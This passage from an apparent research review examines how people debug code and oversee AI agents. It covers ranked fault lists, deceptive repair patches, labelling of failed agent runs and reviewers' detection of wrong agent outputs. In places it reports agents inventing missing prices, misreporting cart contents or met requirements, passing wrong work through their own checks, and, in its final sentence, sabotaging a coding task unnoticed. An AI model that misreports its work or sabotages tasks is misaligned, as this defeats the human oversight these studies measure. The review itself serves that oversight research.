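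Several students also gave up on the NanoXML list because too many of its entries were irrelevant. The faulty line was in the top 1.8% of the program, but 82 other lines ranked above it. Parnin and Orso therefore recommend judging tools by the fault's position in the list rather than by a percentage of the program. They also suggest letting programmers search the list. A search for "colon" or "prefix" would have brought the faulty NanoXML line into the first five results, so even a fairly poor ranking can be useful when programmers can search it for what they already suspect.

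### Later experiments disagree

The largest replication, *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2016), tested 207 participants on 17 debugging tasks and found even less benefit. The ranking tended not to make debugging more efficient, and it may have slightly weakened people's ability to find faults. Participants usually just skimmed the lines the tool pointed out. Those who had looked only briefly at the code beforehand tended to be inefficient.

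These participants were third-year college students working on programs of at most 500 lines, so many of them could probably have read the whole program without being told where to look. *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the ranking did help participants locate faults near the top of the list, although it could still slow them down.

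Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, a study of 36 professionals from two Chinese outsourcing companies. Each had three to four years of experience and tried to fix four of 16 real bugs from four Java projects totaling 257,000 lines. They had the tests but no descriptions of the bugs.

The researchers simulated the ranking tools. They shuffled the lines that had run, moved the faulty line to a random place in either the first five or the 6th to 10th positions, and showed developers only the first ten lines. A third group worked without a list.

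| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time per successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the first five places | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

These are big differences, and all three differences in time were statistically significant. The times leave out failed attempts, which were most common without a list, so they probably understate the benefit. (The significance levels may be too optimistic, since each developer contributed up to four times.)

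A list can help someone who already has the right idea about a bug. In one case, a statistics function divided a whole number by two and lost the fraction. A developer without the list correctly suspected a loss of precision but could not tell which of the program's many calculations was responsible. No one without the list fixed the bug. All three developers whose list had the fault in the first five places fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them paused the program at the suspicious line, saw that the result was a whole number, and knew what was wrong.

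Almost all of these developers started at the top of the list, unlike the students at Georgia Tech. Three quarters read the first five entries in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. After that, they picked entries at random or stopped trusting the list. Xia and colleagues argue that this is why ranking the fault 16th rather than 83rd made no difference in the earlier experiment, since people have already lost confidence in the list by the 16th entry.

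This seems right to me as a reading of both experiments, but it makes the accuracy of real tools crucial.

The simulated lists always contained the fault, but real lists often place it far down. *Enlightened Debugging* by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) provides a rough check. It started with 30 real faults from three Java projects and ranked the code with a version of Ochiai. The fault was in the first five places in about seven of the 30 cases. The researchers dropped the three easiest faults, and the median position for the remaining 27 was 29th.

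Practitioners' stated expectations are similar to those the developers showed in practice. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues surveyed 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries for *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (2016). The respondents preferred a list of methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, to a list of single lines. Xia and colleagues report that about 74% of them would call a tool successful if it ranked the faulty code in the top five. By this standard, the ranking would have failed for about three quarters of those 30 faults.

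But a ranked list can help even when the fault is further down. De Souza and colleagues had 26 participants each look for one bug with a ranked list and another without it. Twelve found the bug with the list and 5 found it without, although the faults were not at the top of the list. More participants also reached the faulty line when they had the list, including some who didn't recognize the bug. Participants took 22% less time on average with the list, but this difference was not statistically significant.

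The same paper describes a test of GZoltar, which displays suspicious code in diagrams of the program's structure. All 20 people who used it found a bug in a 17,400-line program, compared with 7 of the 20 who worked without it. The tool's developers ran the experiment, which used a single planted fault.

There is little other evidence of this kind. Ang and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that cited Parnin and Orso and found only five user studies. Several papers proposed ways to make the results easier to understand, but most tested them on example bugs rather than on programmers.

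### Questions instead of a list

Li and colleagues built Enlighten, a tool that prompts the programmer with questions about the program's behaviour. It uses a ranking to choose a suspicious method call, then shows the call's input and output values. The programmer marks values as right or wrong, or skips the question. The tool then updates its scores and chooses another call.

In the researchers' example, a program stores a stack of items and counts them. The method "pop" removes the last item. It should do nothing if the stack is empty, but it lowers the count anyway. The failing test empties the stack with "clear", calls "pop", and crashes when it calls "peek" to get the top item.

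1. The ranking puts "clear" first, with a score of 1.00, because only the failing test runs it. Enlighten shows that "clear" set the count to 0. The programmer marks this as correct, and the tool treats the answer as an extra passing test, which lowers the score to 0.71.
2. Enlighten shows the crash in "peek". The programmer notices that the count was already −1 when the call began, and marks that input as wrong.
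3. The tool raises the scores of calls that affected the wrong count, and shows "pop" changing it from 0 to −1. The programmer can now see the fault.

The faulty line only subtracts one from a number, which looks harmless. The change from 0 to −1 gives it away.

Li and colleagues tested the fault localization tool Enlighten with 24 graduate students, who each debugged one program with it and one with ordinary tools of their choice. On the two easier bugs, everyone succeeded, taking an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without it. On the two harder bugs, all 12 attempts with Enlighten succeeded, in an average of 9.5 minutes. Without it, 7 of 12 attempts succeeded, and those 7 took an average of 23.2 minutes.

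One of the harder bugs was the NanoXML fault that the ranked list had not helped students find at Georgia Tech. All six students who used Enlighten found the fault, in 4 to 15 minutes. Four of the six without Enlighten found it, in 22 to 30 minutes. This suggests that a ranking can help with a difficult bug if the tool also shows what happened at the suspicious place. The comparison with a plain list is indirect, though, because nobody in this experiment used one, and students in both groups could ask the researchers what a method was supposed to do.

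Enlighten's questions are useful only if the programmer knows what the correct value would be. A programmer can easily see that a stack can't hold −1 items, but a reviewer of an agent's trace has no obvious reason to reject the June travel total. The students also wanted to see where each call fell in the whole run, which suggests that a reviewer who jumps to a suspicious step will still want an overview of the trace.

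Following dependencies is another way to supply context. It beat the best ranking formula on single faults, but that comparison does not show whether programmers would recognize the faults once they reached them.

### When the tool suggests a repair

Automated repair tools not only locate a bug but also propose a change to the code. Eladawy and colleagues tested how such suggestions affect people by asking 40 student developers, with a median of six years of programming experience, to fix four real bugs each from a set of nine. For each bug, the student received no suggestion, the project developers' own fix, a correct fix from a repair tool, or a deceptive one, which passed all of the project's tests but did not properly repair the bug.

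The students did not know which kind of suggestion they had, but the researchers warned them that a suggestion might not help and that passing the tests did not prove the bug was gone.

| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passed the tests | Patch that failed the tests | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
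| Correct, from the project's developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With a correct suggestion from a tool, 98% of attempts produced a correct patch, compared with 38% without any suggestion. (The 14,000% increase in success reported in the paper is an increase in odds.) With a deceptive suggestion, 20% of attempts produced a correct patch, though the drop from 38% was only weakly significant, and 68% ended in a wrong patch that passed the tests. The students rated the deceptive suggestions as lower in quality, but usually submitted a faulty patch anyway. More experienced programmers were no better at spotting the deceptive suggestions.

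These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a repair tool has to be. If more than about 23% of its suggestions are correct, people will produce more correct patches with it than without it. But unless at least about 78% are correct, they will produce more wrong patches that pass the tests. Facebook's repair tool SapFix was in the range where both increase, since developers judged 48% of its patches correct. The estimate assumes that people would respond to every tool as these students did, and Facebook's developers may well have been more careful.

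Of the three repair tools in the experiment, one had learned from past bug fixes, and the others used templates or borrowed from similar code. Today's language models can fix many more bugs than these tools could, and they can explain their fixes. A good explanation could give programmers the context that a ranked list lacks, but a convincing explanation of a wrong fix could make them less likely to reject it.

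### What makes a pointer useful

The experiments are easier to reconcile once their conditions are side by side.

| Study | Participants | Help provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Orso | 24 students, plus 10 in the follow-up | Long list, fault 7th or 83rd | Faster only for the strongest, on the easier bug |
| Xie and colleagues | 207 students | Ranking on very small programs | No gain in efficiency |
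| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | Ten lines, always including the fault | More bugs fixed, in about half the time |
| De Souza and colleagues | 26 people of mixed experience | Ranking, fault not in the first places | More bugs found, no significant gain in speed |
| Li and colleagues | 24 students | Questions about values | Faster, and more of the harder bugs found |

Accuracy matters most at the top of the list, because people stop paying attention further down. A short list that usually contains the fault is therefore more useful than a long one that always does. But the faulty line's position in the list matters less if a nearby line leads the programmer to the right place, as it did in Tetris. For an agent trace, pointing to a short group of steps may therefore work almost as well as pointing to the decisive step, and it would show the reviewer some of the context.

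The benefit also depends on what other information the person has. De Souza and colleagues describe an experiment with 58 participants in which a tool ranked files by how well they matched the bug report. Good rankings helped more when the report did not already name parts of the program. A pointer to the fault should therefore be more useful for a wrong travel total than for a run that stops with an error message, if the tool can find the fault.

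The evidence on expertise is mixed. Stronger students gained more from a ranked list, probably because they could combine it with their own suspicions, but experience did not keep programmers from being misled by deceptive repairs. The difficulty of the bug doesn't fully explain the results either, since questions about values helped programmers with the same NanoXML bug that a list of lines had not helped them solve.

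As in most debugging studies, these participants knew that the program had failed. Someone who has to decide whether an agent's run failed has no failing test to base the ranking on, and may conclude that the run was fine if none of the listed suspects looks wrong.

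## How long do experts take to locate an agent's error, and do they agree?

Researchers who build datasets of failed agent runs need people to read each run and name the step where it went wrong. These labelling projects provide the best available evidence on how long experts take to locate an error carefully and how often they agree.

### Half an hour for a short run

Three experts labelled the 184 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset. For each run, they named the agent and step at fault, explained the mistake in plain language, and noted any doubt about their answer. The logs contained what the agents wrote, but not the full prompts they received.

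The experts first divided the runs equally and labelled them separately. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and they then discussed each of these until everyone agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems.

The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling 184 runs, or 84.3 hours in total, which averages about 27 minutes per run. They split the runs in the first round, with each expert labelling about 61. The hours appear to cover all three rounds, in which case the first reading of a run took less than 27 minutes on average.

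But 126 of the 184 runs were short, with at most ten steps. The average was about 20 steps, so annotation took 1.4 minutes per step. At that pace, the 201-event run in the simulated software company would take about four and a half hours, although people probably speed up on long runs. Zhang and colleagues also left out many long runs. They sampled only 30 of Magentic-One's attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, because the long logs were too complex to annotate.

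The experts' instructions were to "allow for some subjectivity", to blame the agent with the most serious mistake, and to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The experts then had to pick a step by that agent. The paper's formal definition of the error is different: it is the earliest decisive step, whichever agent took it. If one agent makes a small but decisive mistake and another makes a worse one later, experts following the instructions would blame the second agent, even though the first is at fault under the definition.

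### Agreement before discussion

The final Who&When labels reflect a consensus, so they don't show how often the experts would have agreed on their own. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement before any discussion. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including one that fixes software bugs, and recorded the full input to each model call. Their three annotators had at least a year's experience building and debugging multi-agent systems.

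In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha compares the disagreement observed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

An alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed 36% as often as they would have by chance. If two people choosing steps at random would disagree 95% of the time, these annotators disagreed on about 34% of the runs. If two people choosing agents at random would disagree 70% of the time, an alpha of 0.72 means disagreement on about 20%. These conversions are correct only if alpha counts every mismatch equally, and some versions penalize near misses less.

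Chen and colleagues call the agreement on agents substantial and the agreement on steps moderate to substantial. Researchers in content analysis, the field where alpha originated, often apply a stricter standard. They consider values of at least 0.8 reliable and use values from about 0.67 to 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the labels for agents support tentative conclusions, and the labels for steps fall just below the range that does.

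It is also unclear how many runs these figures cover, because alpha can only be computed from runs that at least two people labelled and, according to the paper, the annotators divided the runs evenly. The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, as the Who&When experts had done.

### Marking every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead asked their annotators to mark every error in a run. The dataset contains 148 runs on GAIA questions and SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs. The log files average about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-Bench (a token is roughly three quarters of a word).

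Four annotators with expertise in software engineering and log debugging went through the model and tool calls in order. For each error, they recorded its location, category, evidence and impact. They found 841 errors, or 5.7 per run, in three broad categories:

- **Reasoning:** for example, inventing a tool's result or ignoring an instruction.
- **Planning and coordination:** for example, losing track of earlier information or repeating tool calls needlessly.
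- **System execution:** for example, a timeout or a missing password.

Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors. Many of these did little harm, but others were serious. In one run, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the task.

Annotators took about 30 minutes for the first reading of a GAIA run and 40 minutes for a SWE-Bench run, and were paid $12.66 per run. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes each, bringing the total to about 110 minutes per GAIA run and 120 per SWE-Bench run. At these rates, labelling the whole dataset would take roughly 275 hours, most of it spent on checking.

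Even so, the annotators can't have read everything. Reading 287,000 tokens in half an hour would mean reading about 7,000 words a minute, roughly 30 times normal speed. A few enormous runs raise the average, and the files probably repeat much of the conversation at each model call, but the annotators must still have skimmed or skipped a lot. Unlike the Who&When experts, who visited websites to check facts, they did not check facts outside the log. They could therefore have missed an agent misreporting a web page unless the log included the page's text.

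Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from how rarely reviewers changed a label. In a sample of 63 runs, the reviewers revised the labels on 5.6% of the 444 log entries for SWE-Bench and 5.3% of the 697 for GAIA. But a reviewer who corrects existing labels is less likely to disagree than someone who labels the entries from scratch. Most entries also contain no error, which makes agreement easy. If errors were as common in this sample as in the whole dataset, it contained about 330 faulty entries, and the reviewers' 62 revisions amount to nearly a fifth of that number. Many revisions concerned wasteful tool calls and unsupported statements, which people can reasonably judge differently.

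### Different rules blame different steps

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* lets annotators mark more than one step, but not every error. They mark a step if the agent made a mistake given what it knew at the time, nobody corrected it later, and it contributed to the failure. The paper rejects the counterfactual test used in Who&When, which is whether correcting the step would have saved the task, because annotators cannot rerun the agent to find out.

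The paper's authors labelled 88 failed runs averaging seven steps each. They looked for invented facts, wrong inputs to tools and error messages that the agent failed to handle. Repeating a failed search counted as an error, but trying different keywords did not. On average, they judged that 1.6 steps per run contributed to the failure, though one run had 12 such steps. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, but the paper doesn't report labelling times or agreement statistics.

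Chen and colleagues instead look for the step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts accepts it. They blame the second agent, because the run could still have succeeded if it had rejected the fact. Applied literally, this rule would often place the error at the final answer, since an agent could notice its mistake at any point before that. The annotators evidently did not apply it literally, because in two of the three systems most of their labels fall early in the run.

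The table shows how each set of rules applies to the invented travel trace. In that trace, the agent opened the outdated June file in step 3, misspelt a column name in step 4, and ignored the note about the corrected file when it checked the total in step 7.

| Source | What annotators mark | Likely labels in the travel trace |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One decisive step | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | The step where failure became inevitable | 7 |
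| Deshpande and colleagues | Every error | 3, 4 and 7 |
| *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* | Every uncorrected mistake that contributed | 3 and 7 |

Four careful annotators could therefore understand this run in exactly the same way and still produce four different labels.

### Mistakes, missing evidence and unclear questions

Experts can disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Human annotators likely made this kind of mistake when they blamed other agents after a content filter had crashed Magentic-One's orchestrator. A second reader could correct their labels by pointing to the crash.

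Some logs don't contain enough information to locate the error. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers cannot reliably find the responsible step from the agents' outputs alone. For example, if an agent seems to ignore a piece of information, a reader may need to see the agent's exact input to tell whether it received that information. Experts can't settle such a case by discussing it further, though they might if the log included the agents' inputs.

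Other disagreements arise because more than one step can reasonably be called the cause of a failure. In and colleagues recruited three experts on the freelancing site Upwork, after an interview and a test on sample runs. All three independently labelled the same 289 runs, marking each step that caused the failure and describing what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them which strategy the agents should have followed, and the experts could mark several steps, so this figure isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' alpha.

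Readers can use the written explanations to tell these cases apart. Someone who missed the note in the travel trace would probably change the label after seeing it. Two people who saw the note might still disagree about whether the agent's error was choosing the wrong file or ignoring the warning. Consensus discussions remove both kinds of disagreement, so a unanimous label may hide another answer that was just as good.

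Later work on Who&When suggests that this happened. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the Who&When labels and found that their uncertainty was a major reason language models appeared to do badly. Some logs contain several attempts at the task with different strategies, so more than one step can be a justified answer. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing a step earlier than the labelled one isn't necessarily a disagreement, since the step where a run first went wrong may not be the one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

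A more specific rule can reduce disagreement. When misleading information first appears in a search agent's results, *SearchAuditor* (2026) labels the step that requested it as the error if the request was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misused it. Its dataset also gives a range of acceptable steps around the main one. Such rules make labels easier to reproduce, but they don't guarantee that the labelled step is the best one to fix. Ranking steps by how many experts marked them, as In and colleagues do, shows the alternatives and seems more useful to a developer than a single answer.

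### When language models write the labels

At 27 minutes per run, labelling 1,500 runs would take almost 700 hours. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models for most of this work. The researchers prompted GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the faulty step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three answers matched on 766 runs and two matched on another 346, which gave 1,112 consensus labels. People reviewed only the remaining 384 runs.

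About three quarters of these labels therefore record agreement among language models, so the dataset shouldn't be called human ground truth. Human review can resolve disputes between the judges, but it can't catch a mistake they share, because nobody reviews the runs on which they agree. Shared mistakes are likely, since the judges were trained on similar text and received the whole run in the same way. For instance, all three might accept the check in step 7 of the travel trace as sound and label the error message in step 4 as the mistake. In the same paper, other models that read whole runs matched the human label in at most 27% of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs and 18% of the Magentic-One runs. Some of those mismatches will be due to errors in the human labels, but they are still a good reason to check a sample of the consensus labels by hand.

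Jin and colleagues used these labels only to train their attribution method. They tested it on other datasets, including Who&When and Chen and colleagues' runs, so its scores still measure agreement with people. A method tested on consensus labels could score well by reproducing the judges' mistakes.

For *SearchAuditor*, a language model proposed suspicious parts of every trace, and one of four annotators accepted, corrected or rejected them. A person therefore reviewed every label, but may have been swayed by the model's suggestions, much as programmers often accepted deceptive repairs. Because only one annotator reviewed each run, agreement can't be measured.

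*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for 237 written chains of reasoning, which physicists and language models labelled separately. The lead author then decided the 42 disputed labels without seeing which label came from whom. One person still settled the disagreements, and 63 chains had no human label, but the human labels were independent of the models'.

Researchers can avoid judging natural failures by planting errors in successful runs, so that they know where each error is. Jin and colleagues describe Who&When Pro, a dataset built this way that includes only the runs that then failed. But planted errors may be unnaturally easy to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and, using only the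 agent's written reasoning, in 95% of 3,276 runs from another. Common words such as "already" and "so" were among its strongest clues in the first system. A method could therefore do well on this dataset without tracing how a mistake in one step affected the next.

### Why ordinary reviewers will probably do worse

These annotators worked under favourable conditions. They had relevant experience, and they were paid annotators, volunteers interested in the subject, or researchers labelling their own data. Many could flag doubtful cases and discuss them with colleagues. The Who&When experts and Chen and colleagues' annotators also knew that the runs they were reading had failed, which made the task easier. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* even had a list of the claims that the agent's answer got wrong.

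The choice of runs also helped the experts. Zhang and colleagues left out many long logs, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* removed 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent had not caused the failure or the log was empty. A reviewer at a company can't exclude runs for these reasons and has to work out whether the agent or a broken search service caused the failure.

A developer who knows the system well may sometimes be faster than an outside expert, and doesn't need to match a dataset's label. But the developer would usually have to find the failed run first, and the half-hour estimates don't include the time spent reading successful runs during that search.

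## Can reviewers tell when an agent's work is wrong?

Experts who label failed runs know there is a mistake to find, but someone who asks an agent for a travel total must first decide whether the answer is wrong. Researchers have run a handful of experiments on this, most of them small. In most of the experiments, reviewers accepted between a third and two thirds of the wrong results.

### The price of an aquarium pass

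*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display shows the agent's plan, a sentence or two about each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew how agents work.

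In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits in a year. The answer is

saving = 4 × (2*a* + *y* + *t*) − *P*,

where *a*, *y* and *t* are the ticket prices for an adult, the older child and the toddler, and *P* is the total price of the passes. A $5 mistake in the older child's ticket therefore changes the answer by $20, and a $5 mistake in the adult ticket changes it by $40.

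Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and each of the three wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average price or only weekend prices.

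The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent did not manage to supply them for both. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted default choices like this one unless the participant had asked for something else, so ten wrong answers is a lenient count.)

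For a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent apparently took whichever route needed fewer clicks. Nothing in the trace looks like an error when this happens, so a reviewer has to realize that the agent had a choice.

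Some participants who ended up with one of these ten wrong answers had noticed a problem that they or the agent could not fix, so not all ten were failures of detection. Results were better on the other two tasks, where participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders and five of ten tuna recipe searches wrong. In the wrong pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

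Some people noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Many participants found the display long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries for the second study. Its 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and marked each output as correct, incorrect, or "insufficient information." The full trace was always available next to the summary.

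| Design | What the reviewer sees | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as connected boxes | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, with phrases that open the matching screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and a list of assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

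The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the best and worst designs are only six judgements apart. Each design had its own three questions, and some were probably easier than others. One wrong answer in the specification set was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offers early classes, which many people would doubt before opening the trace. "Insufficient information" also counted as correct for both wrong outputs in the citation set, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. The ranking is a reason to test checklists further, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

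The participants' explanations are more informative than their scores. Six participants said they accepted a wrong output because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the agent's plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. A flowchart of the invented travel trace would have boxes for opening the monthly files, adding up the costs and checking the total. A careful accountant would take the same steps, so the flowchart would look reasonable even though the agent's total is €6,000 short.

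But reviewers also struggled when they couldn't see the agent's process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. One participant pointed out that a reviewer who sees an early error knows at once that everything after it is unreliable, but that this is hard to see in a summary that reorders the steps. On average, participants ranked the full trace as the most helpful display for checking an answer, although they liked it least overall.

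They especially liked the list of assumptions. It addresses the aquarium problem directly, because a reviewer can disagree with the statement "assumes the family does not live in Washington." One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two summaries suggested more confidence than the run justified.

### A better interface and the same misses

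For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full trace. Reviewers could click a requirement to jump to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant it was unclear whether the agent had met it. The researchers again prepared all of this by hand.

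Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary display. In each set, two outputs were right and two were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per output and could use the web freely. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

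*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*.

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages for the old and new displays, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who wrongly accepted an output rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85.

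| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per output | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

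The intervals are so wide that the new interface could have made people much more accurate or somewhat less accurate. Only the last interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. It also assumes that each judgement came from a different person, although each participant judged several outputs. The study suggests that the interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their mistakes, but a larger experiment could overturn either result.

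People accepted 11 of 24 wrong outputs with each display. The paper doesn't state these counts, but they can be worked out from its other figures. Twelve people judged four outputs with each display, so each display had 48 judgements, half of them about wrong outputs. With the new display, accuracy was 77%, which means 37 correct judgements and 11 mistakes. Nobody rejected a right output with that display, so all 11 mistakes were accepted wrong outputs. With the old display, there were 35 correct judgements and 13 mistakes. The confidence ratings for rejected right outputs have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. That leaves 11 accepted wrong outputs. These counts also reproduce the overall confidence averages for both displays.

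Reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, a detection rate of 54%. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer correct outputs. Half of all the outputs were correct, compared with about two thirds of those reviewers approved, so approval was fairly weak evidence that the agent had succeeded. Rejection was much stronger evidence that it had failed, since 26 of the 28 rejected outputs were wrong.

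The new interface may also have made reviewers' confidence less useful for spotting wrong approvals. With the old display, confidence averaged 3.64 when people wrongly accepted an output and 5.05 when they rightly accepted one, so a company could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a wrong approval.

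The green ticks are a likely reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. One participant noticed that a tick looks like 100% confidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar effect among people checking AI answers to questions. They worked more efficiently when they could see either passages retrieved as evidence or a language model's explanation, but those who saw the explanation, which unlike the passages recommended a verdict, were worse at detecting errors.

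Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, and four compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors in other parts of the run. The agent's repeated addition in step 7 of the travel trace could lead reviewers to make the same mistake, because it is easy to check.

These participants may have been more careful than most users. They knew the researchers were testing their judgement, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake. Redoing the task may also have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

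### Code that passes its tests

In a larger experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. This tested how well people review the code an agent produces. Each task involved a single function, and participants could read all of its code, run it and question the agent, so nobody had to search through a long trace.

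Before submitting a task, participants had to make sure the code passed a set of automatic checks. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The remaining two had silent defects, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks.

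One task was to add up members' bills from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code ignored refunds, so if a member paid €50 and got €50 back, the program gives a total of €50 instead of zero. Running the supplied example again doesn't reveal this, and neither does testing a cancelled charge, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The participant has to think to test a refund or notice that the code never subtracts refunds.

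Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned attempts had no usable result.) Success varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The scheduling code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The 39% rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and could easily be half or double that for another set.

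The researchers traced how far each participant got, which makes it possible to see where the checking stopped.

| What happened | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
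| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but most of the failures came from checks that could hardly have revealed the defect. One participant ran the tests and explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example did not include a requirement about upper and lower case, tested that requirement separately, and saw the program fail. The first participant did not ask what the passing tests left out, and the students who accepted deceptive repairs to faulty programs had made the same mistake.

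Five people saw the evidence but misread it, so a tool that directed them to it would not have helped. Similarly, programmers given ranked lists of suspicious code looked at the faulty line and moved on.

Many participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which can work but is not reliable. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten command-line agents, which tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check indicated an error, it was correct 93% of the time on average. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. An agent's report of a bug therefore deserves attention, but its report that a check found no problems is weak evidence that the work is correct, because agents run a check almost every time.

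More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects in this experiment. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%, though the groups are too small for these percentages to be precise. Prior experience with agents made no difference, so practice in delegating work to agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

The defects in these tasks were ordinary mistakes, and deliberate sabotage may be harder to catch. *Coding With "Enemy"* studied more than 100 developers working with agents on a much longer task, and nearly all the developers missed the agent's sabotage.

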